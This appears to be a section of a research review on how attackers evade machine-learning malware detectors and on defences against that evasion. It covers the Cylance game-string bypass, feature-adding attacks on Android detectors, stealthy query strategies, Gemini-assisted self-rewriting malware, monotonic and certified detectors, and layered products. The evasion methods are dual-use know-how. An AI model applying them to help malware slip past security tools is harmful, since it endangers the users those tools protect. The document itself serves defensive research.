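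In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained Android detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them monthly. From July 2022 to December 2024, they reran each attack every month on the latest version. The strongest attacker had full access to the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code to an app. Against this attacker, ten of the eleven existing detectors with no built-in guarantee against added features each let through, on average over time, at least 95.7% of the malware they had caught in its original form. The other, RAMDA, let through 64.4%. Ordinary monthly updates made these detectors little harder to evade.

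In a further experiment, the 400 apps came from a pool in which versions altered by the attacker replaced all the original malicious apps. This helped some detectors far more than others. The attacker's success against DRMD, a detector that itself learns by trial and error, fell from 100% to 26.0%, but DREBIN remained completely defenceless. Even DRMD's F1 was lower than without an attacker, at 32.3 instead of 43.6, partly because it missed some of the altered malware.

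An attacker can also try to avoid the analysts. Herzog and colleagues simulated an attacker who kept altering each app until the detector classified it as harmless with such high confidence that it was unlikely to be among the 400 apps the analysts review. This raised the attacker's success rate from 82.9% to 90.9% against HCC but lowered it from 26.0% to 20.7% against DRMD, so the tactic does not reliably help.

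These experiments did not include McFadden and colleagues' updates with adversarial examples, so it is still unknown how well those updates would hold up against a retrained attacker. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* comes closer to testing this, because it included adversarial training in every monthly update and attacked each resulting detector. But it simulated an adaptive attacker by giving PGD a larger budget, which does not cover an attacker who finds a new kind of change.

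### Evidence from outside the laboratory

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced a way to bypass an antivirus product from Cylance that relied on a learned model. Its researchers had analysed the product and found that the model was strongly biased towards one video game. Adding text from the game to a malicious file often made the file look harmless. According to SC Media, the bias arose because Cylance had put some of the game's programs on an approved list, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

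Estimates of how well the method worked vary. Skylight's statement, which the AI Incident Database reprints, reports success with all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and with close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, reports a success rate of about 85%, and 50% in Cylance's own tests. It judged that the method required little effort from an attacker in either case. Cylance disputed Skylight's claim that the method was a "universal bypass".

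The case shows that outsiders can study a deployed detector and find one change that works on many different programs. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) reports that Skylight published without telling Cylance first, so potential attackers could learn of the weakness as soon as the defender did. This was a demonstration by researchers, however, and is not evidence of how often criminals used the method. Removing the game's influence on the model would stop this text from working, but only a new search of the repaired model could show whether it has other biases that different text could exploit.

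A public challenge in classifying adversarial malware, organised by a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in the same year, produced a result more favourable to defenders. The winning entry used a form of adversarial training based on very small changes. Li and colleagues' survey notes that the winners knew nothing about the attack, so defenders can sometimes do well without knowing the capability set, despite the survey's general conclusion. However, the win shows only that the entry did better than its competitors. It does not show how the entry would perform once attackers had studied it.

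In November 2025 Google described PROMPTFLUX, malware that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own source code and saves the disguised version. Cybersecurity Dive reported that one variant rewrote all of its code every hour, but that some components were inactive. Google did not attribute the program to a specific group and said it was only starting to see this type of activity.

Hourly rewriting is a serious problem for signatures, but its effect on a learned detector depends on whether it changes the features the detector uses. A new version that requests the same permissions and makes the same calls may well get the same score. Rewriting also provides no feedback on which versions a detector would miss, so by itself it is closer to random search than to an adaptive attack.

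Random search can still be effective if the attacker can check the detector's verdicts. Herzog and colleagues tested an attacker that knew nothing about the detectors' features and added randomly chosen pieces of harmless code until the verdict changed or it reached 100 additions. It succeeded 62.3% of the time on average against detectors without a guarantee, compared with 96.4% for the attacker with full access.

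Two later reports describe attackers adopting these tools more widely. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that AI had made attackers more productive at developing malware in the last quarter of 2025. The May *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a transition to using generative models on an industrial scale. It draws partly on investigations of real incidents, which makes it good evidence that attackers' working methods are changing. If new variants become quicker to produce, a detector that stays fixed for a month will face more of them before its next update. But "industrial scale" describes attackers' work in general, including finding software flaws and breaking into networks, not how often rewritten malware evades a learned detector.

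## Slowing evasion and ruling it out

To show that a defence slows attackers down, researchers have to measure how much effort evasion takes. Showing that it rules evasion out requires a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's decision, a guarantee called certified robustness. Neither adversarial training nor defensive distillation comes with such a proof. Some detectors built with other methods do, but they detect malware less well as a result.

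### What an evasion costs

A hardened detector may force attackers to make more changes to each program, send more test queries, use more computing time, risk exposure, or discard more altered programs that no longer run. These demands do not always increase together. Herzog and colleagues' white-box attack needs about a billion arithmetic operations per step against an ordinary neural network that detects Android malware, but only about a million against MalSets, the detector they propose. The attack always evades the ordinary network, but it never evades MalSets, because nothing an attacker adds can lower MalSets' score.

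For attackers without a copy of the detector, researchers usually count queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object that a query the system flags as bad can cost the attacker an account, while an accepted one costs almost nothing. They propose

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. Their experiments used images, not malware. At least half the queries of every existing attack they tested landed in the class the attacker was trying to escape. The most economical attack made 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

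Many of these attacks look for the boundary between an accepted input and a flagged one by repeatedly halving the distance between them, so about half the tests are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead started from the accepted input and moved towards the flagged one in small steps, which triggers only one flag per search. Against a commercial filter for explicit images, the original attack needed 225 queries and triggered 172 flags, while the stealthier one needed 311 queries and triggered 79. By their formula, the stealthier attack is better for the attacker once a flag counts about as much as one ordinary query. If a platform restricts an account after seven violations, the attacker needs 12 accounts instead of 25.

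Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging defences by the number of flags an attacker triggers before succeeding. In the example, an attacker who adds *c*, *d* and *e* in turn and tests each version triggers two flags before the third version passes. This measure would suit a malware detector that runs on the vendor's servers. Avoiding flags is probably harder with programs than with images, because nobody can turn a harmless program into a malicious one through tiny steps that all still run.

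Being flagged doesn't hinder an attacker, however, if they can test on a private copy of the detector. According to Microsoft, malware authors usually adjust a program offline until antivirus products miss it, and underground services will do the testing for them. Moving models to the cloud forces attackers to skip the tests or run them where the vendor can watch. An attacker can also avoid flags by working on a substitute model, but the result may not transfer to the real detector.

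Whether a higher cost deters attackers depends heavily on how often they can reuse an evasion. If finding an evasion costs F, and each use earns v and costs m, then N uses pay off when N · (v − m) exceeds F. Suppose hardening raises F from $1,000 to $10,000. Spread over 10,000 infections, the increase is 90 cents each, which is unlikely to stop a criminal campaign. Someone attacking a single target has to recover the full $9,000 increase from that target. The Cylance bypass had a low cost per use because text from one game worked on many different programs.

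Work that attackers must repeat deters them more than a single large effort. One example is checking that an altered program still works. Rullo points out that attackers have to run and analyse each variant, and that the search may not produce even one success. A detector that requires a new search for every program, or after every update, makes attackers repeat this work.

### Limiting the weights

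Melis and colleagues give the training rule for Sec-SVM, the hardened variant of the DREBIN classifier. It is that of an ordinary support vector machine with one added condition on every weight:

lower bound ≤ wₖ ≤ upper bound

An added feature can then lower the score by no more than the size of the lower bound. Suppose the bounds in the example are −1 and 2, and training pushes every weight to its bound. The malware with *a* and *b* scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. An attacker must add all four features *c* to *f* to lower the score to −1, whereas three were enough against the original detector.

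This guarantees only that three additions can never evade the detector on this malware. A real detector has thousands of features, and the attacker can usually find more to add. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, cite a fall in Sec-SVM's detection rate from 95% to 60% under attacks that only add features. Herzog and colleagues' white-box attacker evaded Sec-SVM every time. Sec-SVM also did worse than plain DREBIN on unaltered apps, with an F1 (multiplied by 100) of 26.9 against 30.5.

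If the lower bound is 0, no number of additions can lower the score.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

A classifier f is monotonic if raising any feature never lowers its score, so f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′ in every entry. An attacker who can only add features therefore cannot make such a classifier miss malware it would otherwise detect, even with full knowledge of the model and no limit on the number of additions.

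In the example, the defender sets the weights of *c* to *f* to 0. The malware now scores 4 whatever the attacker adds, even if the capability set grows to include *f*. But the harmless program with *a*, *d* and *e* rises from −2 to 3 − 1 = 2 and becomes a false alarm. The defender can lower the bias from −1 to −4, which brings that program down to −1 and still catches the malware with a score of 1. But a second malicious program that contains only *a* then drops from 2 to −1, and the detector misses it.

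No choice of bias lets a monotonic detector catch the malware without also flagging the harmless messaging app with features *a* to *e*, because the app has every feature the malware has. Herzog and colleagues measured how often this kind of overlap occurs. With a vocabulary of 10,000 features, 32% of malicious apps had all their features in a single harmless app. The share was 3% when the detector read every string in each app.

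The features, like the classifier, have to be monotonic. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, sorted about 200,000 features of Windows programs by how easily an attacker could change them without risking the malware's function. They kept a feature if it was hard to change in at least one direction. Imported functions qualify because they are easier to add than to remove. A trusted company's digital signature is easy to remove and hard to obtain, so they reversed that feature, setting it to 1 when the signature is missing. They dropped features that an attacker can change at will, such as network addresses, leaving about half of the original set.

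At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic detector caught 61.9% of new malware, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary detector that used all the features. Incer and colleagues call this loss of 13 percentage points the cost of security. Some of the loss comes from discarding features, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the monotonic constraint.

*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) shows that a monotonic neural network can be easier to evade than an ordinary one when the features are not monotonic. The widely used EMBER feature set includes the proportion of each byte value in a file, which an attacker can lower by adding other bytes. On EMBER, a monotonic network resisted eight attacks on 71.5% of the malware tested, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. The researchers then chose 40 features that are hard to reduce,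 and every monotonic model they trained on those resisted every attack.

They also prove a converse: every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotonic one on suitably processed features. This has limited practical use because the robust detector's own verdict can serve as the only feature. Requiring monotonicity therefore need not reduce detection in principle, but the proof doesn't show how to find features that avoid the reduction. The published losses in detection are mostly large.

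| Study and detector | Measure | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incer and colleagues, boosted trees | Detection at about 1% false positives | 74.6% | 61.9% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, neural network, 40 features | Area under the curve | 89.9% | 69.0% |
| Gimenez and colleagues, boosted trees, 40 features | Area under the curve | 92.3% | 76.2% |
| Herzog and colleagues, linear model | F1 × 100 | 30.5 | 23.6 |
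| Herzog and colleagues, boosted trees | F1 × 100 | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Herzog and colleagues, neural network | F1 × 100 | 37.5 | 13.1 |
| Herzog and colleagues, MalSets | F1 × 100 | 48.1 | 38.4 |

A random forest trained on Gimenez and colleagues' 40 features had no guarantee, yet it resisted the attacks on 98.5% of the malware and had an area under the curve of 94.6%. A defender might well prefer it to the certified models, though the 98.5% may not hold against a stronger attacker, because the attacks used only the detector's outputs and stopped after 60 seconds. The certified models' 100% would still hold against such an attacker.

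### Non-negative neural networks

Fleshman and colleagues made a detector monotonic by forbidding negative weights. During training, evidence that a file is harmless still helps set the bias, which determines how much malicious evidence the detector requires. After training, evidence of harmlessness has no effect on the score. They report that attacks that add content to a file almost never evaded their constrained version of MalConv.

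They also argued that a network is safe if the weights and inputs of its last layer are non-negative, although their own code constrained every layer. When Herzog and colleagues applied only this last-layer condition to an Android network, the white-box attack still succeeded 100% of the time, because added features could lower values in the earlier layers. Constraining every layer stopped all the attacks but reduced F1 from 37.5 to 13.1.

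MalSets loses less because it constrains only the weights in its last layer. It turns each feature string into a list of numbers and keeps the largest value at each position. If an app's two features give (3, 0) and (1, 2), the app's summary is (3, 2). Adding a third feature with (2, 5) makes it (3, 5). Adding a feature can never lower a maximum, so non-negative weights in the last layer are enough. MalSets can also use strings that first appeared after training, which a model with a fixed vocabulary ignores. In Herzog and colleagues' data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period were new.

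MalSets kept its F1 of 38.4, the highest of any detector in the study, when an attacker altered every malicious app and the monthly updates included the altered versions. Its unconstrained version scored 36.7, or 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep the altered apps away from the analysts. On unaltered apps, the unconstrained version scored almost ten points higher than MalSets. The guarantee is therefore worth the lower F1 on unaltered apps only if much of the malware is altered to evade the detector. These results come from one collection of Android apps.

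A monotonic guarantee rules out evasion by adding features, but only for malware that the detector already catches. Even a detector that never raises an alarm is monotonic. The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who remove or disguise malicious features, for example by packing the program, or those who corrupt the training data. Fleshman and colleagues accept this and argue that forcing attackers into such changes is valuable because they take more effort.

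*Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (Kouzemtchenko, 2018) started from a fully constrained network and relaxed the constraints to recover accuracy. Incer and colleagues instead kept the guarantee for part of the malware, using a combined detector that raises an alarm if either a monotonic or an ordinary model does. It caught 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%, nearly as much as the ordinary detector alone. The monotonic model accounted for 56 of the 73 percentage points, and an attacker cannot undo these detections with the easy changes the researchers listed.

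Microsoft added monotonic models to Defender, its antivirus product, in late 2018 and runs them alongside ordinary ones. The monotonic models detect less malware overall, but Microsoft credits one of them with blocking malware that no other model caught on an average of 200,000 devices a month. This is good evidence that the idea is practical, though the figure is Microsoft's own and the company gives no false-positive rate. In Microsoft's examples, some criminals had posed as legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates, so a valid signature was no longer good evidence that a file was harmless. The monotonic models ignored the certificates and could still catch such files.

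*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line can only raise the probability of malware, so a program cannot lower its score by mixing in harmless activity.

### Certificates from voting

Smoothing can defend against attackers who overwrite a file's content, provided they do not overwrite too much. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) uses this approach for detectors that read raw bytes. The detector splits the file into chunks, classifies each one separately and takes the majority verdict, so changing a few bytes affects only a few votes.

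Suppose a detector splits a malicious file into 20 chunks of 1,000 bytes, classifies 15 as malware and five as benign, and goes with the majority. Overwriting a chunk can change only that chunk's vote, so malware keeps at least an 11 to nine majority if an attacker overwrites up to four chunks. A continuous stretch of 3,001 bytes can touch at most four chunks. The detector can therefore certify its verdict against every possible overwrite of that length without searching for an attack.

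If the attacker appends chunks instead, the original votes don't change. Nine new benign votes leave malware ahead 15 to 14, but a tenth produces a tie. An attacker who can append without limit will eventually win, and a monotonic detector rules out this attack. Inserting bytes in the middle shifts everything after them and could change every later chunk. The chunk method deals with this by first padding each section of the file to a whole number of chunks.

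Voting can also make a detector miss ordinary malware. If someone hides malicious code in three chunks of an otherwise harmless program, the other 17 chunks may outvote them even without an attack on the detector.

*RS-Del* (2023) replaces the chunks with random deletion. The detector makes many copies of the file, deletes most of the bytes from each at random, classifies what remains of each copy, and takes a vote. Suppose it deletes each byte with a probability of 99.5%. If an attacker has replaced 128 bytes, the chance that all of them are deleted from a given copy is 0.995¹²⁸, or about 53%. When that happens, the remaining bytes are the same as they would have been for the original file. The attack can therefore change at most 47% of the votes, so a file that had 98% of its votes for malware keeps a majority.

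Certified accuracy is the share of test files that the detector both labels correctly and can certify for a given size of change. Random deletion gave MalConv a certified accuracy of 91% for changes of up to 128 inserted, deleted or replaced bytes. The detector estimates the vote from a finite number of copies, so each certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty.

A change of 128 bytes is small for malware. In one of their training runs, Lucas and colleagues appended bytes equal to 1% of a file's size, which is more than 128 bytes for any file larger than 13 kilobytes. By the calculation above, even a unanimous vote at a deletion rate of 99.5% would certify only 138 bytes. Gimenez and colleagues reject smoothing because malware authors have no need to keep their changes small. This objection is strong against random deletion and somewhat weaker against chunk voting, where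 the certified stretch grows with chunk size.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (2026) lists several later versions, including DRSM and CertRob. DRSM applies chunk-like voting to MalConv, and CertRob certifies a detector of malicious PDF files. None of these certificates covers an attacker who packs or rewrites the whole program, because doing so can change every vote.

### What Cohen's theorem implies

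In *Computer Viruses*, first presented in 1984, Fred Cohen proved that no detector can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program is a virus, meaning one that copies itself into other programs. Suppose a perfect detector D existed. Someone could write a program that runs D on itself, spreads if D labels it harmless, and does nothing if D labels it a virus, so D would be wrong either way.

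The theorem rules out a detector that always gives an answer and is right about every possible program. It does not show how many mistakes a detector must make on the programs people use, so it cannot explain an attack success rate of 90% or a false-positive rate of 4%. It also allows a detector that errs in one direction only, such as one that flags every program able to modify another.

It is also consistent with the guarantees above. A monotonic model's proof shows that certain changes cannot reverse a verdict, but not that the verdict was right. Anyone can check the proof from the model's weights.

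Rice's theorem, a related result from 1953, limits how far such guarantees can go. It implies that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A detector whose verdict stayed the same under every rewrite that preserves a program's behaviour would be deciding such a property, so it would have to give every program the same verdict. A useful guarantee therefore has to cover a narrower set of changes, such as adding features or overwriting 3,000 bytes.

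### Whether layers add protection

Commercial products usually combine several detectors. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) built an open version of the design that vendors describe. It has three layers: 236 signatures with a list of known harmless files, a model that uses static features, and a neural network that uses reports from an emulator. In the standard version, the emulator examines every file that the earlier layers neither flag nor recognise as harmless. In faster versions, the static model can clear a file if its confidence is high enough.

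The researchers altered 700 malicious programs by padding them or adding sections from harmless software. The standard version was the most robust against almost every type of attacker, but it took more than four seconds per file on average, about ten times as long as the others. The extra layers seem to add protection, but unevenly. The signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks when attackers did not know them, but only about 25% when attackers knew them and avoided triggering them. The emulator layer rarely stopped a program that had passed the first two layers, and it stopped almost none in the version that trained it on the fewest files.

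Extra layers add protection only if they miss different programs. If three layers each miss 30% of altered malware and their misses are independent, 2.7% gets past all three. If they all miss the same programs, 30% still gets through. Ponte and colleagues conclude that a system's robustness is not the sum of its layers' robustness.

How the layers are connected also matters. If the static model can clear a file by itself, the attacker has to fool only that model, and the guarantee of a monotonic model placed behind it is lost. Incer and colleagues' combination avoids this because either model can raise an alarm that the other cannot cancel. Microsoft feeds the outputs of its models into a further model, so the product keeps the guarantee only if a low score from an ordinary model cannot outweigh an alarm from a monotonic one.

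Layers can also increase the defender's workload during an attack. Added content makes files slower to analyse, and programs that pass the first two layers go to the emulator, which takes about eight seconds per file. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether attackers could overload a detector this way. Their attacks did not target the emulator layer or search against the complete system, so the system is probably less robust than they measured.
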